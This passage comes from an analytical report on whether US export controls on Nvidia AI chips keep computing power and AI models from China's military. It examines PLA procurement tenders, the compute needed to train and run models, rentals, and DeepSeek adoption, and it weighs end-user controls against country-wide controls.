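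So the evidence supports Bresnick's concession that image recognition often needs no advanced chips. The modules that run it in flight also fall outside the AI chip thresholds, though the strongest one comes close. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module performs 1,035 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,035 × 4 = 4,140, against a threshold of 4,800. NVIDIA advertises twice that speed, 2,070 trillion, which would give a TPP of 8,280. But the advertised speed assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and the 2023 rule counts only the speed without it.

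Under the density test, a data-centre chip with that TPP would still come under the strictest control if it were smaller than about 700 square millimetres. The test does not apply to Thor because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) puts a car computer from the Thor family in category 4A994, a lightly controlled class of ordinary fast computers. Civilian buyers in China can generally get such products. Russian buyers legally cannot, but Jetson modules have turned up in the wreckage of Russian weapons.

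Thor, whose developer kit costs $3,499, can also run language models. In Nvidia's tests, it produced 12.6 tokens (pieces of words) a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and about 80 a second with 32-billion-parameter models, while handling up to eight requests at a time. For one user, its speed is limited by how fast it reads memory, because it must read every parameter to produce each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, enough for about eight tokens a second. An H100 reads memory more than ten times as fast.

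### Sixteen chips for one laboratory

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run models of those two sizes, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. McFaul and Bresnick report that it wanted the chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, roughly how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. "DeepSeek-70B" was almost certainly a smaller model that DeepSeek had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

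At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and the smaller one 64. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the larger model needs two chips and the smaller one needs one. Sixteen chips hold five copies of each model, with one chip left over, and could answer a few hundred people at once.

Sixteen H100s seems a lot for one laboratory's research project, and the laboratory most likely meant to retrain the models on its own data. To adjust every parameter, standard training software keeps about 16 bytes for each one instead of two, because it stores the parameter at two precisions, its next correction, and two running averages of past corrections. For 70 billion parameters, that takes up 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The number may also just reflect that H100s usually come in servers of eight.

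The sixteen H100s have a total TPP of about 253,000 (about 15,800 each), some 2% of the 12 million allowed under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The laboratory could rent 47 times as much computing power at a foreign data centre without reaching that limit, although other rules on military users might stop it.

The request is tiny compared with China's supply. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Even if each had only a quarter of an H100's computing power, sixteen H100s would equal less than 0.01% of that year's output, and China's total stock is larger still.

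The order is fairly typical for the PLA. Many of its requests for Nvidia hardware are for a single eight-chip server or rented time, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) calculated that the average contract Nvidia's Chinese partners won from blacklisted or military-linked buyers was worth about $250,000. That is roughly the American price of one server with eight H100s, though not all of those contracts were for Nvidia products.

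### Building a leading model and using one

Sixteen chips are too few to train a leading AI model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 H800s. Sixteen H100s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H800s, would need about 20 years.

Even that figure understates the computing power required, since it leaves out earlier experiments. For example, *It's All Training* (2026) counts every cluster job in a project that made synthetic training text for a set of small models. Of 16,044 H100-hours, only 6,145 went into producing the final text, and exploration took the rest.

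The leading American laboratories do not publish chip-hours for their newest models. Disclosure standards are low: *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about their models, asks for a training total to only one significant figure. The most recent detailed accounts come from smaller projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) listed about 53,000 H200-hours for the further training of an existing model, excluding tests and discarded runs. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the PLA laboratory's sixteen chips could repeat that training in about four and a half months.

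*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a European model whose developers did their own pre-training, in which a model first learns from raw text. Pre-training took 5.7 × 10^22 operations and about 250,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which averaged 21% of their top speed in the main stage. At that efficiency, sixteen newer H100s would need about six and a half months, so a patient military laboratory could make a modest model of its own.

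Frontier models need far more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is nearly 9,000 times as many as EngGPT2 took, and would take 100,000 H100s about six months at a third of their top speed. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than PLA units were seeking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

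Rizzo's figure applies to building such a system, but an army needs far fewer chips to use one. Training V3 took 2,048 chips two months. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, and two servers with sixteen H100s between them have nearly twice that much memory, so a PLA unit could run the whole model on them. The commercial laboratory has already paid for the training, and the model's parameters are free to download.

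The PLA's small clusters are therefore useful only because others train models on large ones. This strengthens the supporters' case for slowing China's commercial laboratories, as long as those laboratories produce the best open models the PLA can get. If an American company released a better open model, the PLA could download that instead.

### Simulating weapons and radar

Weapon designers simulate how radar waves scatter off an aircraft, how air flows round a hypersonic missile, or how a warhead implodes. Their programs divide space into small cells and time into short steps, and calculate each cell from its neighbours. Halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. Designers can use almost any amount of computing this way, and the amount they need depends on how much error they will accept.

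For comparison, the American nuclear weapons programme installed ASC Purple at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2005 to simulate nuclear explosions in three dimensions. It could do roughly 100 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the precision that such simulations normally use. An H100 does 34 trillion, so three of them match Purple's speed, but it would take more than 600 to match its memory of about 50 terabytes. The laboratory's current machine, El Capitan, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators.

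TPP is a poor guide to this kind of work. At 64 bits an H100 would rate only 34 × 64, or about 2,200, a seventh of its official rating, because its designers built it mainly for the short numbers that AI uses. In 2021, supercomputing specialists reported that China had two exascale computers, both using Chinese-designed processors. An exascale computer can do at least 10^18 operations a second at 64 bits, so each would equal about 29,000 H100s for simulation. China could give weapons designers time on these computers even if it could not buy from Nvidia.

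PLA units still ask for Nvidia hardware for such work. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2025 tender for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A server in the laboratory is easier to use than a share of a national supercomputer, and much scientific software runs on Nvidia's CUDA. Engineers can also train a neural network on a physics program's results and use it to get approximate answers in seconds, a task that does suit AI chips. There is no public figure for how much computing the PLA's simulations take. On this evidence, the controls make weapons simulation less convenient but do not prevent it.

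### Cyber operations

According to Tom's Hardware, one PLA cyber unit wanted A100 servers to run Hashcat, a program that recovers passwords from their scrambled form by guessing. An ordinary keyboard has 95 characters, so there are 95^8, or about 6.6 × 10^15, possible eight-character passwords. One A100 can make roughly 100 billion guesses a second against the weak scrambling used by older Windows systems, so a server with eight of them would try every such password in a little over two hours.

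The eight-chip server would take about nine days to get through the nine-character passwords and nearly two and a half years to get through the ten-character ones. A thousand chips would get through the ten-character passwords in a week but would take almost two years for eleven characters. Going from eight chips to a thousand therefore lets the attacker handle passwords just over one character longer, so one server provides most of the benefit for this job.

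AI agents make cyber operations far more open-ended. In an agent, a language model works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. McFaul and Bresnick found that in March 2025 a PLA unit asked for a cyber training system that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

DeepSeek's figures help to estimate how many chips such agents would need. In early 2025 the company published figures for one day of its public service, which used about 1,800 H800s on average. They produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at about 21 tokens a second for each user, so each chip handled about 50 conversations at once. At that rate, a thousand agents working without a pause would occupy about 20 chips. Larger models need more computing power per token, and agents may reread long files at every step. If that made each agent need ten times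 as much computing power, a thousand agents would need about 200 chips.

### Whether a few thousand chips are enough

Nvidia has made the strongest claim that the military's needs are small. Asked about military-linked universities seeking its H200 chips, a spokesperson dismissed the idea that China's armed forces would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said the country had domestic chips for every military use "with millions to spare", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. The spokesperson didn't count those uses, but the claim can be roughly checked.

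The business-intelligence firm WireScreen found about 500 records of PLA units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025. If each unit wanted one eight-chip server, the total would be 4,000 chips over seven years. Processing text also takes relatively few chips. In one day, DeepSeek's 1,800 chips processed about 270 billion tokens of new material, or nearly 400 million pages. Even an intelligence service that collected every document it could would struggle to use that much capacity.

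Video analysis could use a lot of computing power. Suppose the PLA wanted a model that can describe a scene, rather than a simple detector, to watch 10,000 camera feeds at one frame a second. At very roughly 1,000 tokens a frame, the feeds would produce about 860 billion tokens a day, three times DeepSeek's daily intake of new text. Processing them would take several thousand chips, or fewer if simple detectors first filtered out the uneventful frames. A state that gives its army first pick of chips could still supply that many. A few thousand chips, or perhaps ten thousand, would cover nearly everything that the public tenders describe.

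The tenders are mostly small purchases from commercial suppliers, so a large military cluster would probably not appear among them. The CSET study also ends in December 2024, when AI agents could do little useful work without help, so small orders from the years it covers are weak evidence about what the PLA will want in 2027.

Supporters of controls reply that AI agents make the ability to run AI at large scale a military advantage. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, made an early version of this argument in 2023. The South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* reports his view that the controls would affect anything "computing intensive", including running the most advanced models as well as training them. In the same article, the Chinese military researcher Zhou Chenming said, in effect, that China had developed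 its own substitute chips for its military's supercomputers and language models.

The strength of Heim's point depends on how many agents an army can use. Breaking into one network might take dozens or hundreds, which a server or two could run. But searching all the important software an opponent relies on, before the opponent's own agents find and repair the flaws, is a race in which each side gains from having more agents. Weapons research is a similar race, if agents can do it. If each agent needed as much computing power as DeepSeek's did in 2025, a million agents would need 20,000 chips. If each needed ten times as much, they would need 200,000. Even a large state could not set aside that many without civilian companies noticing, and a tighter national supply would then limit the army directly.

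The rule on remote access leaves a gap. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent at one data centre without a licence could run nearly 40,000 agents on a model like V3. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when the rented chips are used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. This closes some indirect routes but does not lower the limit.

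Nobody has shown publicly that the PLA runs agents on anything like this scale, or that a hundred thousand of them would achieve much more than ten thousand. The sceptics are right that a few thousand chips can meet much of the need for the uses the PLA has advertised. If large numbers of agents prove decisive in cyber operations or research, that will no longer be true. In any case, the best agents will need a model that someone has trained on a very large cluster.

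### What is not known about the PLA's own computers

No public source gives the PLA's total computing power. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents, and the CSET study covered only unclassified tenders. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects had produced working systems. Outsiders do not know how many Huawei chips the PLA has, how much time its units get on national supercomputers, or whether companies such as Alibaba run models for it on their own machines.

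It is also unclear whether the PLA has a large AI cluster of its own. Public tenders show no big orders, but this is weak evidence, since the armed forces would have good reason to buy a cluster in secret or through a state defence company. Satellite pictures would not settle the question either, because ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary commercial data centres use.

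## How China's military obtains chips and AI models

The PLA buys or rents chips from Chinese suppliers and adopts models that civilian companies have already trained. Inspectors could in principle stop chips on their way to a PLA laboratory, but nobody can stop the laboratory from downloading a free model. Export controls can affect the model only earlier, by leaving the company that trains it short of chips.

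### Buying chips before the controls

In 2020 the PLA could order American-designed AI chips more or less openly. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET report, examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded that year and individually identified 97 AI chips. Nearly all were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and made in Taiwan and South Korea. The report found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

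Most of this trade was probably legal. None of the seven Chinese companies that supplied the chips was on the Entity List or the list of military end users, and CSET thought it likely that none of the chips needed an export licence. The rule on military end users did not cover chips that foreign factories made and shipped from outside the United States, which is how most AI chips reach China. The sample is small, at 24 contracts, and the PLA chose what to publish. But the contracts show that a military buyer could get AI chips without smuggling them, by ordering from a company that Washington had not listed.

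### Buying chips since 2022

China's military kept ordering American AI chips after the United States restricted their sale to the whole country. The largest study of these orders is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In it, John Costello, a former White House cyber official, analysed more than 3,800 records that Chinese military and government bodies published between 2019 and 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip. He also traced 374 companies behind the transactions, from publicly listed national firms to one-person businesses that existed only to bid on contracts from a single blacklisted buyer.

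Every major branch of the PLA appears among the buyers, including units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer of American AI technology among the service branches, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In 2023 one cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. Costello interprets the purchase as equipment for a test range, where operators practise breaking into the systems that Western organisations use.

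The A100 appears in 177 of the 540 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The other 220 or so list some other chip, and the suppliers also bid for products that need no licence. Some of the A100 requests may date from before autumn 2022, when Nvidia could still sell that chip freely in China. The total therefore overstates the number of requests for banned chips.

Most units ask for a single server, but the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the distributor Digital China a contract for a cluster of 474. The contract was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), or 835,000 yuan a server. That buys only about three H100s at the prices Chinese universities have lately paid, so the servers probably held older chips or fewer than eight chips each. If each did hold eight AI chips, the cluster would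 have about 3,800, roughly as many as all the other requests combined if those were typically for one eight-chip server.

#### From a tender to a delivery

Tenders and contract awards show what a unit wanted and what a supplier promised, but they do not confirm delivery. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that WireScreen's records do not show whether controlled chips ever reached the military. Costello nevertheless told The New York Times that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping it.

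A single order doesn't prove that the chips were delivered, but other evidence makes it hard to believe that most of the orders went unfilled. Chinese law requires public purchasers to check that a supplier can deliver before they sign a contract. Several blacklisted institutions state on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Reuters found 35 patents that mention A100s, most of them from the National University of Defense Technology and other institutions that do research for the military, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*. One of the applications dates from June 2025, although the laboratory may have had the chips since before the controls. The PLA and its research institutes certainly have Nvidia chips, but the total is unknown, and the number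 they obtained after 2022 is even harder to estimate.

The count could be too high or too low. A unit that fails to find a supplier and advertises again is recorded twice and may never get any chips. Secret purchases leave no public record, and some units ordered servers of an approved Chinese brand with American chips inside, which a search for foreign brands would miss. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has some interest in finding hidden buyers, while Nvidia benefits if none are found.

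#### What the controls cost the PLA

The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a principal research institute of the Cyberspace Force, is the clearest case of a unit that struggled to buy American hardware. After the rules of 2022 and 2023, some of its requests went unfilled, and it had to reissue them in another form. Other units lowered their technical requirements or turned to less conspicuous suppliers. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt. He describes the controls as friction that slows the PLA down and raises the cost of each stage without stopping the purchases.

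Delaying a military computing institute by a year helps Washington, but it helps much more if every new rule causes another delay. The records give some support to both a one-time delay and repeated ones. Requests for A100s continued after the chip was banned in 2022, and requests for H100s and H800s continued after the rules of October 2023. By then, the PLA already had suppliers who knew how to get restricted goods. Since most orders are for a server or two, one successful reseller can meet a unit's needs for years. Supplying tens of thousands of chips would be harder, and nobody has found public evidence of such an order from the PLA.

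### Universities with defence ties

Much of the more recent evidence is about universities. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which train engineers for China's weapons makers and are all on the Entity List. At Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, 26% of the graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to defence contractors, according to a table in The Wire China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, often as small items in large orders. C4ADS thinks this almost certainly understates the flow, because it counted only chips named in the documents and covered about six months. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling into China as a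 whole at hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents through 2025.

Several of these cases have only a weak connection to the armed forces. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include equipment for a medical AI platform at Peking University's health centre, a telecoms research institute's management system, and a request from Shanghai Maritime University for chips to control a container terminal remotely. The maritime university had not yet awarded that contract, and its military link is that it has supplied a ship design institute belonging to a state defence group. By that standard, most large Chinese universities would count as military buyers. The findings are better evidence that restricted chips circulate in China than that the PLA gets them.

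Northwestern Polytechnical is a stronger case. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $125,000), according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. But the buyer was its management school. Its cybersecurity school had bought two more a month earlier, according to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. Neither purchase notice was still accessible when CNA's report appeared.

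A graduate of Beihang University, another of the seven, told The Wire China that only a small part of its work was for the military and that most of his classmates simply wanted good jobs. He compared Beihang with American universities that do research for the Pentagon. Scholars of China reply that the Communist Party controls Chinese universities in a way that has no American equivalent. Both accounts can be true, and an exporter still could not tell which laboratory a chip would end up in.

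### Renting instead of buying

Northwestern Polytechnical has rented more chips than it has bought. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to adapt AI models. One cost 441,700 yuan, or about 11 yuan (around $1.50) per chip-hour. At that rate, the money the management school spent on buying two H200s could have rented two continuously for more than four years. Another of the university's institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

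Nvidia did not get its first licence to sell H200s to China until February 2026, so the chips in those servers cannot have come from licensed sales to China. Either somebody had already brought them into the country against the rules, or they were in a data centre abroad, where renting them to Chinese customers was not clearly illegal at the time.

The PLA itself also rents computing time. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth up to 20 million yuan for chip time to Paratera, a commercial computing company. The full 20 million yuan would rent about 230 H800s for a year at the 10 yuan an hour that one supplier quoted to a Chinese university. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA unit that asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

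When a military user rents chips within China, an export agency can see almost nothing, because the user sends jobs to a commercial data centre and nothing crosses a border. The remote access rule of November 2026 applies to exporters and data centre operators, so it does little to constrain a Chinese company that already owns the chips.

### What the PLA wants civilian models for

The PLA also benefits from the computing that companies such as DeepSeek have already done to train their models. In August 2025 one unit requested a system built on a DeepSeek model that could translate several languages, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick found other requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. In March 2025, only two months after DeepSeek released R1,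 the model that made it famous, a unit in Anhui published the request for a cyber training system mentioned earlier.

Requests that mention DeepSeek are a tiny share of PLA purchasing. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted dozens in six months on a platform that publishes around 25,000 notices a day. In its own review, Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders, according to BusinessWorld, but it could not verify all the notices in the Jamestown study.

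Private companies, not the big state defence groups, won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown examined. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a private firm from Shanxi whose computers run mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. The 2020 contracts in *Silicon Twist* included no orders for high-end Chinese chips, but by 2025 a supplier could win PLA contracts by advertising them.

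The PLA still requests American chips for the same kind of work. In August 2025, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, it made three requests for at least eight H20s to run the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, and the model takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A single server of chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market could thus run the best Chinese model of the time.

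PLA researchers write about DeepSeek's models with enthusiasm and some confusion. Jamestown cites experts at an army academy who recommend V3 over R1 for small vehicles because they consider V3 more compact, but the two models are the same size, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Other researchers suggest running DeepSeek on drones. The full model needs about five times the memory of Nvidia's strongest Jetson module, though much smaller versions would fit. These articles show what officers hope for and are not reliable evidence of working systems.

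### Why nobody can withhold a released model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a customer, limit what the customer does, or close the account later. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it to a machine with no internet connection, retrain it on secret documents and run it indefinitely. The developer cannot tell who is using that copy and cannot recall it.

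Licence terms do little to stop an army from using a model it can download. In 2024, researchers from institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta could object, but it had no way to recall a model they had already downloaded.

Ending the open release of Chinese models would do little to keep them from the PLA. If DeepSeek or Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the PLA could still hire the company or a contractor to install a private copy on military computers, and Chinese companies could not realistically refuse. The PLA would lose the convenience of downloading the models, while foreign users, including Russia's armed forces, might lose access altogether. Open release therefore matters most to armies without AI laboratories of their own.

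### From fewer chips to a weaker army

The case for slowing China's civilian laboratories holds only if fewer chips lead to weaker or later Chinese models, and those models leave the PLA worse off. McFaul and Bresnick infer both effects from the tenders, which show that the PLA wants the models but don't show how much a delay would hurt it.

#### Do fewer chips mean weaker models?

Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, according to The Wire China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that China still has much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of export restrictions (UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026)). A laboratory with less computing power can run fewer experiments and cannot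 train models as large, so it is plausible that the restrictions limit the models Chinese laboratories can build.

Distillation weakens the effect of chip restrictions. A laboratory sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples from R1 to improve several smaller open models, including the Llama-based one that a PLA laboratory later wanted to run on sixteen H100s. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, the total was 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used in V3's initial training.

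McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories have distilled American models. No chip rule prevents this, because the questions sent to the American models and the answers they return travel over the internet. A distilled model is usually somewhat weaker than the original and can appear only after it. Distillation can therefore shorten the delay that a chip shortage causes, but it is a poor way to take the lead. It also requires a decent model to start from, and training that model still takes a lot of chips.

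#### How much does a delay matter?

Suppose the best Chinese model is L months behind the best American one, the PLA needs D months to test a new model and put it to use, and the American armed forces need U months. The PLA is then using models L + D months old by American standards, the American forces are using models U months old, and the American military lead is

lead = L + D − U

Chip controls affect the gap between American and Chinese laboratories, but not how quickly each military adopts new models. If the laboratory gap is six months and both militaries take a year to adopt a model, the American military's lead is six months. Controls that widened the gap to twelve months would double that lead. But if the Pentagon took two years to adopt a model and the PLA took one, the twelve-month lead would disappear.

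Nobody outside the PLA knows D. The Anhui unit's request came two months after R1, and many of the AI projects that Probasco and colleagues studied had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA tries new models quickly. Putting one into a system that commanders will trust in a war could take much longer. A delay in the laboratory would delay the army by the same amount whether D is short or long. If D is long, though, that delay would be a smaller part of the army's total wait, and officers could use the time to prepare data and procedures for the next model.

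The value of a delay also depends on the task. Translation and summarising only require a model that is good enough, so the controls delay the army only until a Chinese model reaches that standard. In breaking into networks or defending them, the side with the better model may keep an advantage for as long as the gap lasts. Among the uses in the tenders, a lasting gap would therefore matter most for the cyber training system and least for the translation system.

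#### Chinese hardware rules

Beijing itself wants to move the PLA off American chips. Regulations encourage the armed forces to buy Chinese technology, and many of the procurement requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on domestic chips, and Zhipu, another AI lab, reportedly trains its models on Huawei chips.

If the PLA runs its models on Huawei chips anyway, a ban on selling it Nvidia servers achieves little. The argument for controls then rests almost entirely on training, where Chinese laboratories have depended on Nvidia most. That dependence is shrinking too, at a rate that depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make. The preference for domestic goods is also less strict than it looks, because some of the "domestic" servers in WireScreen's records were to contain American chips.

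#### Obstacles that have nothing to do with chips

Jamestown cites PLA researchers who complain that DeepSeek's response times are unsteady, that tests are too small to support conclusions, and that other people cannot reproduce results when networks are under stress. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worry that secret data could leak, that adversaries could tamper with open software, and that nobody could check the automated reasoning behind a decision to kill.

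An earlier CSET review by Bresnick of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare found that defence experts had much the same concerns. They doubted that the PLA could collect and manage the data it needs, or that commanders would trust the results. The PLA has little combat data of its own because it last fought a major war in 1979, and buying more Nvidia chips will not fix that shortage.

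The main dispute is whether better models would ease these problems. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and it can label images or generate training exercises where records are scarce. But commanders who distrust a system because they can't see how it reaches its conclusions may distrust a more capable one just as much. PLA experts also want military testing to confirm any claimed advantage, which takes time with any model. Jamestown's researchers include limited compute and training chips among the hurdles, but the other constraints reduce what the PLA would gain from more chips.

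Chip controls probably delay and weaken Chinese AI models somewhat, and the PLA adopts those models soon after they appear. Nobody has yet shown that the controls' effect on models has changed what the PLA can do in the field. The tenders can't be used to show this, because the tender process ends before a system goes into use.

### How Huang's denial fits the evidence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China's armed forces "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick also quote him as saying that China does not need Nvidia's chips to build its military. Nvidia spokespeople have said that the quantities of chips involved are trivial and that restricted chips are useless without the company's support, software and maintenance. They have also said that it would make no more sense for the PLA to depend on American technology than for the Pentagon to depend on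 Chinese technology.

As far as anyone can tell, the denial is right that China's military does not depend on American chips. Public orders are for few chips compared with China's supply, and the military uses Huawei chips for much of its AI work. A planner who expected a war over Taiwan would also be unwise to build a weapon around a chip that only the enemy could replace.

The PLA wants and uses Nvidia chips, and units in every branch have asked for them by name for years. Most of the requests look like they are for short projects, and a laboratory with a two-year project has little reason to care whether it can buy the same chip in ten years. Even the Pentagon has unexpectedly found Chinese parts in its equipment. In 2022 it briefly stopped accepting F-35 fighters because a magnet in the engine contained a Chinese alloy. The lack of official support is not much of a barrier either. Nvidia's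 software is easy to download, and Thubron mentions a surge in Chinese businesses that repair its restricted chips.

Costello asked Nvidia how many advanced chips in PLA hands it would consider acceptable. Nvidia can hardly name a number, and its critics have not said how many chips would cause serious harm. A few dozen would greatly help a team adapting a model for cyberattacks but would barely affect China's overall military strength.

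Huang has also changed his position on smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anybody was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, but admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). His change of position removes one reason for thinking that smuggled computers could not have reached China's military, though it doesn't show that they did.

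His denial does not cover AI models. Nvidia can truthfully say that a PLA unit running a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips uses no Nvidia hardware, but DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia H800s.

### Controlling the user or the country

The United States has tried to keep chips from the PLA both by barring sales to named users and by restricting sales to all of China. These controls differ in what exporters must find out and in who bears the burden.

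| | End-user control | Country-wide control |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must know | Who will finally use the chip, and for what | Where the chip is going and where the buyer's parent company is based |
| How a PLA unit can still get chips | It orders from any Chinese reseller that is not on a list | It finds a supplier who already has smuggled stock, or rents computing time |
| Effect on the models the PLA adopts | None, because the laboratory that trains them is a civilian buyer | Slows the laboratory, unless it can smuggle, rent or distil enough to make up the loss |
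| Who else pays | The universities and companies on the lists | Every company, hospital and university in China |

The export lawyer Kevin Wolf told The Wire China that anything shipped from the United States to a university on the Entity List, even "a toothbrush", needs a licence and will not get one. But companies in China may legally sell a listed university some Nvidia products if these were made outside the United States, fall below the technical thresholds and contain few controlled inputs. CSET researchers estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. Suppliers can also win military contracts before Washington lists them. Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to the Cyberspace Force, and Washington did not blacklist it until 2024.

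In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that supplied AI to the PLA were newcomers from outside the traditional defence industry. Export-control lists work best against a small, stable group of arms makers, so they are less suited to these suppliers. Governments could list all of them, but new ones can register within days.

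*Silicon Twist* reached the same conclusion about lists in 2022, but it warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate American allies and endanger the American chip industry. It favoured rules based on the technical features of high-end chips, which would not affect ordinary trade. The October 2022 rule did set technical thresholds, but it applied them to every buyer in China, so in effect it is an embargo on high-end chips.

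Country-wide controls have also been unclear about which buyers they cover. For over a year after the Trump administration dropped the global framework in May 2025, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter rules, argues that American firms may have sold these subsidiaries an unknown number of high-end chips in that time. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that such sales required a licence, but it let the buyers keep using the chips they already had.

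Country-wide controls have limited the PLA's direct chip purchases somewhat more than lists of restricted buyers did. In 2020 military buyers could order chips through ordinary companies without breaking American rules. Since 2022 they have faced failed tenders, unfamiliar suppliers and lower specifications. If these were the only effects, they would be a modest benefit from a restriction on every buyer in China, and a government that cared only about direct purchases might prefer lists, inspections and prosecutions of smugglers.

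The H200 policy of January 2026 partly returns to controlling who uses the chips. A licensed buyer in China must screen its remote customers and keep military users off the chips. But even if Alibaba met these conditions, it could train its next Qwen model on licensed H200s and publish it, and a PLA laboratory could download the model the same day without anyone breaking the terms of the sale.

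## How much computing power the controls deny China

Unless the controls leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have, they cannot slow the laboratories whose models the PLA adopts. Nobody can measure that loss directly, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. But analysts can estimate how much computing power China has, and licence applications for sales to Chinese companies roughly indicate how much more those companies wanted.

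### Counting China's chips

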